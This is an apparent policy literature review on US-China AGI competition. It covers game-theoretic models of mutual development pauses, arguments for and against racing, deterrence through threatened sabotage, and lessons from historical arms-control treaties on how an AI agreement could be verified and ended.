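| The follower has as much compute as the leader, is six months behind and gains nothing from diffusion | Never |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

In Gan's illustration, matched safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, which makes the pause more valuable and cheating less tempting. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. After that, the pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so the game no longer applies.

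### How far to trust the dates

Many of the physical inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months of full-speed development, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way and the 12-month catch-up time. The 81 percent share for diffusion is derived from these judgments, and nobody has measured it. The AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for a five-year pause that Gan uses as a test case. Gan chose the national payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and acknowledges that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence.

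How long cooperation lasts depends on the chance of catastrophe. Gan's payoffs assume milder dangers than the scenario behind the rest of the model, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At 80 percent, a leader that discovered a covert project would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research during the pause slowly makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation then holds only until month 10.4. If full-speed development instead carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a pause is worth too little to justify the monitoring, and cooperation ends almost at once.

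The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. Yet in Gan's calculation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the top of the capability range first, because its research is much faster than the follower's. If only getting there first matters, the follower gains little by cheating. The date of 18.9 months applies if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it to disable its rival's programme.

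Deterrence here is also weaker than most defence ministries would accept. A 32 percent chance of discovery makes cheating a poor bet on average, but a government that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of success. On Gan's figures, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for at the start of the pause would have only a 49 percent chance of catching a covert project in time.

The model leaves out some things that matter in real negotiations. Monitoring costs only money in the model, but inspectors who count a country's chips might also learn things that help an enemy attack it. The model treats each country as a single decision-maker with fixed values, so it has no elections, company lobbying or disagreements between ministries. It also leaves out false alarms, which could make agreement harder, and repeated renewals, which could make it easier.

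Several conclusions do not depend on the exact numbers. As long as the follower's research capacity keeps growing, the time a paused leader has to respond shrinks each month, even if its visible lead stays the same. In every variation Gan tried that had a response window at all, the window was shorter after two years. The closer the rivals are in compute, the shorter the window is from the start. Negotiators could therefore require faster detection in each year of a pause, or plan an earlier restart. They could also limit the growth of compute, since that growth shrinks the window.

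The reduction in danger from a pause is far less certain. In the model, a two-year mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other's AI. If it cannot, and the other country finishes developing its own AI, the chance is still 79 percent.

### How much safety a delay can buy

A pause is useful only if people learn enough during it to make later AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a regulator that might want to promise both a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe in any month and a delay of no more than 12 months to any stage of development. The delay is limited because a rival might overtake the country if it waited longer. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

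In Gan's scenario, if developers had learned nothing about safety, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. They would have to halve its danger 5.8 times. Each halving would take 2.9 months if a lab spent all its compute on safety research, so the work would take at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, counting 18 of full-speed development and 12 of permitted delay. Keeping both promises therefore becomes impossible if safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as Gan assumes.

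Staying above that minimum doesn't guarantee success, because the lab also needs compute for development. Gan proposes that the lab spend the first year entirely on safety and then follow its original development path a year late. Compute will have quadrupled by then, so development will need only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. With this plan, the lab can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Gan does not settle whether any plan works between 57 and 69 percent.

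At 69 percent, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers would receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of those services over five years. The plan also depends on early lessons remaining useful for much stronger models. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete, safety research would have to be more productive than Gan assumes.

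Monthly limits on risk can still allow a high cumulative risk. The industry-wide ceiling in this scenario is a hazard of about 0.049 a month, which would by itself allow a 77 percent chance of catastrophe over 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger because people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer. In that case, rules that limit the share of compute used for development raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

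A sensible domestic rule can also become harmful if a rival keeps racing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan tests a monthly ceiling that lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. If the follower keeps racing, the same rule raises the global chance from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late in development and lets the follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. Rules that reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research do much better because they spread the delay over the whole period. The best version Gan tested cuts the global chance to 41 percent.

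An agreement with the rival would relax the 12-month deadline. If it extended the acceptable delay to 18.9 months, the regulator would have 36.9 months instead of 30, and the minimum productivity of safety research would fall from 57 to 47 percent of Gan's assumed level.

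## Strategic arguments for racing, deterrence and restraint

Strategists argue about how much a state would gain by reaching AGI first, which game theorists have to assume, and about what rivals would do to stop it. Some want the United States to win the race, some expect rivals to deter each other by threatening sabotage, and others want both sides to refrain from racing. Most write from the American side and have to guess what Beijing believes.

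### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake. He also argued that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage and work more on safety, and then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

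In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing as four premises before they criticize it:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- A state that controls AGI while its rivals do not will gain a strategic lead, an advantage large enough to give it lasting power over them. AGI could do most work and speed up science, and economic superiority would become military superiority.
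- A rival with a strategic lead would be a grave threat. An authoritarian one could spread totalitarian rule and make it permanent.
- A rival is already racing, or is likely to start.

Supporters add that waiting may not make AI much safer. Safety researchers need capable systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not apply to them, and capable AI could do some of the research itself.

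A government might race even if it takes the dangers seriously. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes racing but gives an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If American leaders consider these outcomes equally bad, racing halves the risk.

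Versions of the argument have official support. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. In September 2026, as Rendall and colleagues report, President Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A month earlier Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. People can use these slogans without endorsing Aschenbrenner's plan, since, as Katzke and Futerman point out, a country can seek a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence.

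Sarah Kreps defends faster development on different grounds, arguing that it could make relations between rivals more stable. Her essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House and RAND. Rendall and colleagues cite the essay among works suggesting that AGI could reduce the misjudgements that lead to war.

The easiest part of the case for racing to challenge is the claim that a lead gives developers time for safety work. A lead helps only if the leader stops when its tests show that the next system would be dangerous, and a race puts pressure on the leader to continue. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next replaces it. A leader is freer to stop than a follower, as supporters of racing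 can reply, but a lead of about three months would not let it stop for long.

Theft could shorten that time further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would keep out the best-resourced state attackers. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead for safety. They note that Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

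### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They agree that superintelligence could give one state overwhelming power, but expect its rivals to prevent this. They argue that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project if it sees that the rival is about to gain such power or lose control of its AI. If every major power knows this, in their view, none will dare to bid for dominance.

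Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is named after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. Its proponents want it to last for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

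*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default outcome. It cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of these targets had nuclear forces comparable to those of China or the United States, so the precedents show only that states will sabotage weaker opponents.

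In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work if the United States leads and China feels threatened. Each estimate assumes that the steps above it hold.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70 percent |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60 percent |
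| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60 percent |

Multiplying these personal estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. The estimates also imply about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down.

MAIM depends on states being able to tell when a rival's project has become dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that AI that automates its own development could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say this would take months to years. They add that intelligence agencies already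 have strong reasons to spy on foreign AI projects.

Spying may not be enough to measure a rival's speed-up precisely. METR could not do this for Anthropic even with access to internal data, and a foreign intelligence agency would probably have less information.

States also need to agree roughly on what would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" is too vague and propose acting when AI carries out AI research fully autonomously, instead of assisting human researchers as it does now. A company could approach that point gradually, however, without any single step that would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals, for example, have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining how destructive it must be. But everyone would notice a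 cyberattack that shut down a national power grid, whereas a rival might not notice a company handing its research over to AI.

The two sides also disagree about whether sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is vulnerable because it depends on enormous data centres, fragile chip supply chains and companies with weak security. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research institute RAND, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Both could be right, since delaying one project is much easier than shutting down a national industry. Even a successful delay would be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers manage without giant data centres.

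A credible threat may still fail to deter. In an earlier critique, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller pointed out that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so a state may prefer to continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because a state that continued would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and would have reason to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. Even if they are right, MAIM might only slow a determined state rather than stop it.

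Escalation is the most serious problem with MAIM. The RAND critics foresee a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's projects so anxiously that it may misread them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if developers learn to resist covert sabotage, a state could carry out its threat only by open military attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone endorses MAIM. They want governments to discuss limits in advance, respond in small steps and build up verification. They are right that a frightened state might attack even without MAIM, but they also expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage, which would make an attack easier to justify.

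### Protecting AI projects instead of threatening them

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would disperse and defend its own programmes, watch China's closely and avoid falling far behind. It would also strengthen its infrastructure and prepare the public for AI-assisted attacks. Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal response to danger.

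*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends ways to make the American AI industry more resilient and to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it.

A government would find it hard to combine these plans with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, because mutual vulnerability restrains each side. Delaney suggests that a government that favours MAIM should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see its projects and disrupt them without missiles. However, terrorists could also steal poorly protected models more easily, and preventing such theft is one aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Strong protection is also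 risky, because a rival may see a sealed, heavily defended project as preparation for a bid for dominance.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a government that cares only about its own country. They warn of misuse, preventive war, sudden or gradual loss of control, and a series of smaller disruptions that could lead to social collapse. Technical work to make AI follow its makers' intentions directly addresses only a sudden loss of control. The other dangers also require laws, institutions and agreements between states. A race leaves less time to build these and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

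Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify racing also give reasons against it. If superintelligence could defeat any military, losing control of it would be as dangerous as losing to a rival. A state could pull that far ahead of all others only if its AI improved extremely quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the leading state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign governments, so an American victory could end American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

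Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. The United States and China share an interest in avoiding loss of control, whoever is ahead. Rendall and colleagues therefore recommend sharing safety research even without a wider agreement. The United States did something similar during the cold war, when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

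China might race even if the United States does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that a state cannot realistically be certain its rival will race regardless, and that one country's race makes its rival more likely to join. They do not say what a state should do if it were certain. In 2025 they saw little sign that an AGI race had begun, because governments had invested relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers still published many leading models.

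Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. They noted that Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win a race would be unlikely to do. Washington's November licensing rule for overseas data centres suggests the opposite. China's public behaviour also does not rule out a covert project, so restraint would be safer with some means of verification.

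Imperfect verification could be enough to justify restraint. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States would do better to hold back if inspections lowered the chance of a Chinese project from 20 percent to below 10 percent. They think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work because it would need the very largest data centres, although they accept that better algorithms or distributing training across many sites could change this. Plans for enforcement are less developed, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals beyond severe economic sanctions.

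### Would a rival strike first?

If the winner of the race would gain lasting power over everyone else, the leader's rivals have a strong motive to stop it before it finishes. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leader. Rivals that can steal its research can keep up, so it will not gain a lasting lead, but rivals that cannot steal it may attack.

They consider three ways the leader might avoid this. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, so the leader would not need to race either. The leader might keep its project secret, but the project's size and electricity demand would make that difficult. Or its rivals might expect to win, but they would expect that only in a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

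Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a state with a motive to attack might not do so. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack may not disable the rival's programme, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either starting a war over a data centre that appears harmless. But in the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, more likely to end in war.

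Suppose Chinese leaders see a 40 percent chance that the United States will dominate them, and believe an attack would halve that chance. If they consider nuclear war just as bad as domination, attacking makes sense only if it carries less than a 25 percent chance of nuclear war. They could also wait, steal the technology or negotiate.

If the winner would gain decisive power, a first strike becomes more likely but not certain. Even a moderate risk of war can undermine the case for racing. In Katzke and Futerman's example, racing lowers the risk of disaster from 20 to 10 percent. If racing also carries more than about an 11 percent chance of an equally disastrous war, the United States would be safer holding back.

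### How large a lead would be, and who would believe in it

All these arguments depend on how far ahead a state would have to be to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest thinking of AI progress as a series of levels, where a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either superpower could get so far ahead, since the two countries are probably only months apart.

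Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a small lead into a very large one. METR's findings at Anthropic give this some support. If the leader now progresses twice as fast, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before. The gap would still close if the follower sped up too, or copied the leader's work.

A large lead in AI might also take years to become military power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, and points out that scientists must still test discoveries and factories must still make goods. To dominate a nuclear power, a state would also have to neutralize its nuclear weapons. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempt to do this. Delaney thinks dozens of warheads might survive such an attempt. Jackson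 (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that a country's gains from AI depend on what remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. The country that moves fastest could therefore gain less than a more careful rival.

Rivals will act on what they believe about a lead, even if they are wrong. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not think a decisive defeat is approaching and see using AI as just as important as having the best model. That could change if AI suddenly improved, or if Beijing took American rhetoric literally. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which proposed that democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and possibly an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese leaders who believed this was American policy would have reason to fear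 for their survival.

Reassurance is difficult because a state with overwhelming power could break any promise it made earlier. Delaney mentions one possible solution, in which the United States builds its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to create a replacement without this safeguard. But Washington might not want to limit itself so severely, and Beijing would need a way to check that the AI the United States actually used had the safeguard.

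## What earlier treaties between rivals show

Rival governments have negotiated limits on dangerous technology for about a century, usually without trusting each other. Their successful and failed negotiations are the closest thing to direct evidence of how an AI treaty might work.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs, and it formally offered to give them up. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied this attempt to control a new technology before an arms race began and looked for lessons that might apply to AI.

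The offer began as a report that a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed in March 1946. Its expert consultants thought inspections alone would not be enough. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no state would gain too much if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of the process.

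President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress found acceptable, to present the plan. Baruch revised it to remove the veto in the UN Security Council on atomic matters, threaten violators with swift punishment, and begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets first, and the United States could then have backed out and kept its bombs. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a proposal that would have put the first risk on the United States instead: all states would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and the veto would remain.

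In December ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would probably have failed even with better diplomacy. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to trade it away. Rough military equality might have helped by making a symmetrical bargain easier to find. The United States and China are closer to equality in AI than the superpowers were in 1946, although in a close race both sides are also tempted to take less care.

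The episode also bears on whether a state would attack to preserve its lead. Several American generals favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten one. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute American restraint partly to a war-weary public, poor intelligence about targets and a shortage of bombs, of which the United States had only 13 at the end of 1947.

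### Why inspections can make a deal impossible

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse to let inspectors go anywhere because inspectors who look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the country. The paper considers the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, that states fear secret cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by allowing such inspections. A workable deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

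Coe and Vaynman express this as a game in which one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The state receives a reward *S* for complying, which it loses if it is caught or if it succeeds and reveals its new weapons. An attempt costs *k*, and success brings a gain of *G*. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, the state complies if

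[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Suppose λ is 10 percent, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. Monitors then need to catch at least a third of attempts if *G* is 50, and at least 89 percent if *G* is 100. Suppose also that any inspections able to catch more than half of attempts would reveal enough for a successful attack. A deal is then possible when *G* is 50 but not when it is 100, because a deal over a more decisive weapon requires more openness.

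Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. Its Special Security Office both concealed those programmes and protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

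Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few weapons and supplies it had.

The superpowers worked around the problem in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Both had come to see "anytime, anywhere" inspections as too dangerous, so they agreed on narrower ones. The Americans also devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left a factory without revealing the details of permitted missiles.

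### Five agreements compared

The five agreements below differ widely in membership and in how much outsiders could check.

| Agreement | Members | What outsiders could check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 190 states, but not India, Pakistan or Israel | Inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites | In force, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
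| START (1991) and New START (2010) | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | Each side inspected the other's nuclear forces | New START expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran, the United States and five other powers | Inspectors visited reactors and centrifuge plants, but not military bases | The United States left in 2018 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 189 states | No inspectors | In force, with repeated accusations of cheating |
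| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals (1987) | Almost every state | Governments report their own production and trade | In force, and no state has withdrawn |

A large membership does not show that an agreement works. As Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin admitted to a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violating it, and Russia accuses the United States. The convention has no inspectors, so these countries have no routine way to settle their disputes.

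New START also expired without a replacement, despite its detailed inspections. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. It later offered to observe the limits informally for a year after the treaty expired, but the United States had not formally replied by the expiry date, as Liang reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

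China has never joined an agreement to limit nuclear arsenals, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no record of keeping such an agreement with each other. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

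Coe and Vaynman thought that, as their theory suggests, the Iran deal excluded military bases because inspections there could have given the United States targets for a future war. That war began in late February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes. In June the head of the UN's nuclear agency called for "very strong" checks on any new Iranian pledge, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). In September the agency referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, but the council's sanctions committee was paralysed, as Kossaify reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026).

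By November, calls were growing in Iran to reconsider its membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. PressTV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) blames attacks on nuclear sites for a loss of confidence in inspections. PressTV is an Iranian state outlet with an interest in that explanation. But whether or not the attackers used information from inspections, other governments may conclude that opening their sites to inspectors will not protect them.

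The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging of the five, but it addressed an easier problem. Manufacturers could sell substitutes for the chemicals it restricted, and no state feared that a rival would gain a decisive military advantage by secretly keeping a supply of them.

### Would AI be easier or harder to inspect?

Coe and Vaynman, who do not discuss AI, explain that inspections are more dangerous when a weapon is small, resembles civilian goods or shares a site with other secrets.

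By these standards, a large data centre is like a battleship, since it takes months to build and a rival could probably count such buildings from space. The work inside is more like aircraft production, because the same chips can serve customers or train a dangerous model. Limits on the number of large data centres might need little cooperation to verify, but verifying limits on how companies use them would require access.

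Private ownership could make that access safer. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at civilian sites with no role in security, in countries where the press already reports a great deal. Data centres lose this advantage once armed forces depend on them, and in China the government controls the press. Inspectors might also learn training methods worth stealing, or which power lines and cooling systems to attack. Threatening to sabotage rivals' data centres as a deterrent would therefore make an inspection agreement harder to reach.

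The great powers could have made air forces easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles and aircraft, including civilian ones. Inspectors would not have had to tell military machines from civilian ones, but the economic cost would have been enormous. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar ban on mechanized vehicles as a theoretical option for land forces. A ban on all large AI data centres would raise the same problem, since AI is worth far more to the civilian economy than nuclear technology was in 1946.

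Other differences also weaken the comparison with earlier treaties:

- Governments controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI. A treaty would have to bind firms that may lobby against it.
- A state can destroy a missile in front of witnesses, but it cannot easily prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.
- A warship's weight remained a useful measure for years. A limit on training compute becomes less strict as better algorithms get more out of the same chips.
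- Extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate after any attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding to a state's power.
- Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do. Governments may have to agree on AI before any comparable disaster.

### How agreements end

An AI agreement also needs a way to end, because strict limits would delay medical and economic benefits as well as dangers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None of these treaties sets out conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Most of their exit clauses are for states that want to leave early.

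Several arms treaties let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". The state largely judges this for itself. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, because it wanted protection from terrorists and hostile smaller states. When North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, many members refused to recognize its departure.

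Negotiators could omit a withdrawal clause, but international law would still allow a state to leave in some circumstances, such as a fundamental and unforeseen change in the conditions on which the treaty was based. Finke suggests that this might apply to an AI agreement if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking the agreement's members.

Finke assumes that NATO countries and China have agreed on a cap on training compute, similar to the one in a recent draft treaty on superintelligence. The members would raise the cap when some condition was met. Finke proposes four tests for that condition:

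- Accuracy: it should reflect whether AI has really become safe enough, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- Verifiability: everyone should be able to tell when it has been met.
- Sovereignty: it should leave states enough control over their own decisions that they will join and comply.
- Precedent: a similar condition should have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and grades the main options as follows.

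| Condition for relaxing limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations advance far enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

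The most accurate condition has little precedent, and nobody has yet defined "far enough". A record without incidents is easier to check, but even if weaker AI behaved well under the cap, stronger AI could still prove dangerous. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. People often cite the physics laboratory CERN or the satellite organization Intelsat as models for a joint project, but such a project would require states to give up a great deal of control.

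Finke's solution borrows from the ozone agreements. In 1985 governments agreed to study the problem but set no binding limits on emissions. They added limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves faster, Finke would impose limits immediately and postpone the decision on how to lift them. A new organization would have five years to propose conditions for lifting the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

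This means a state that wants to race can simply reject every proposal and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests that approval from only some members could be enough, which would weaken a single state's power to block. But a major power might not join if others could overrule it.

### Four months' notice

Finke would also let a member withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement has bought enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and has begun to build a data centre for them. Members would need to be free to respond before that state catches up.

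The fastest plan for a data centre of a gigawatt or more, roughly the scale Finke assumes for the cap, takes 12 months. The fastest completed data centre for frontier AI took about four months. If the outsider built its data centre in four months and the notice period were 12 months, a member that gave notice on the first day of construction would have to obey the cap for eight months after the outsider finished. With a four-month notice period, the member would be free of the cap on the day the outsider finished, or two months later if it took two months to detect the construction.

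Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which four months' notice of withdrawal falls at the 28th percentile. That is fairly short but not extreme, since New START and the Biological Weapons Convention require only three months. Faster construction would justify a shorter period, while reliable monitoring of outsiders' chips could allow a longer one. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

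The same notice period could be too long if a member cheated. In Gan's model of a pause, the leader has 5.74 months to respond to a covert project that starts after two years. If the leader had to give four months' notice before restarting its own programme, inspectors would have less than two months to discover the project. A treaty could avoid this by letting members suspend the limits as soon as inspectors confirm a serious violation.

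### The problem with famous cases

Most of this evidence comes from a few well-known negotiations, which are not a fair sample. Suppose rivals would like to limit 100 technologies but reach agreement on only ten, all of them easy to monitor. If eight of those treaties last, a historian who studies only treaties will find that 80 percent succeed. The historian can infer almost nothing from that figure about the other 90 technologies, and AI may be more like those 90.

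The record can also look worse than it is, because disputed withdrawals and broken promises attract attention, while a minor agreement that did its job and quietly ended may not. Finke's survey covers only a handful of prominent treaties, so it cannot show that no treaty has ever contained a condition for success. The American National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States often keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Such cases exist, but they do not show how often treaties fail.

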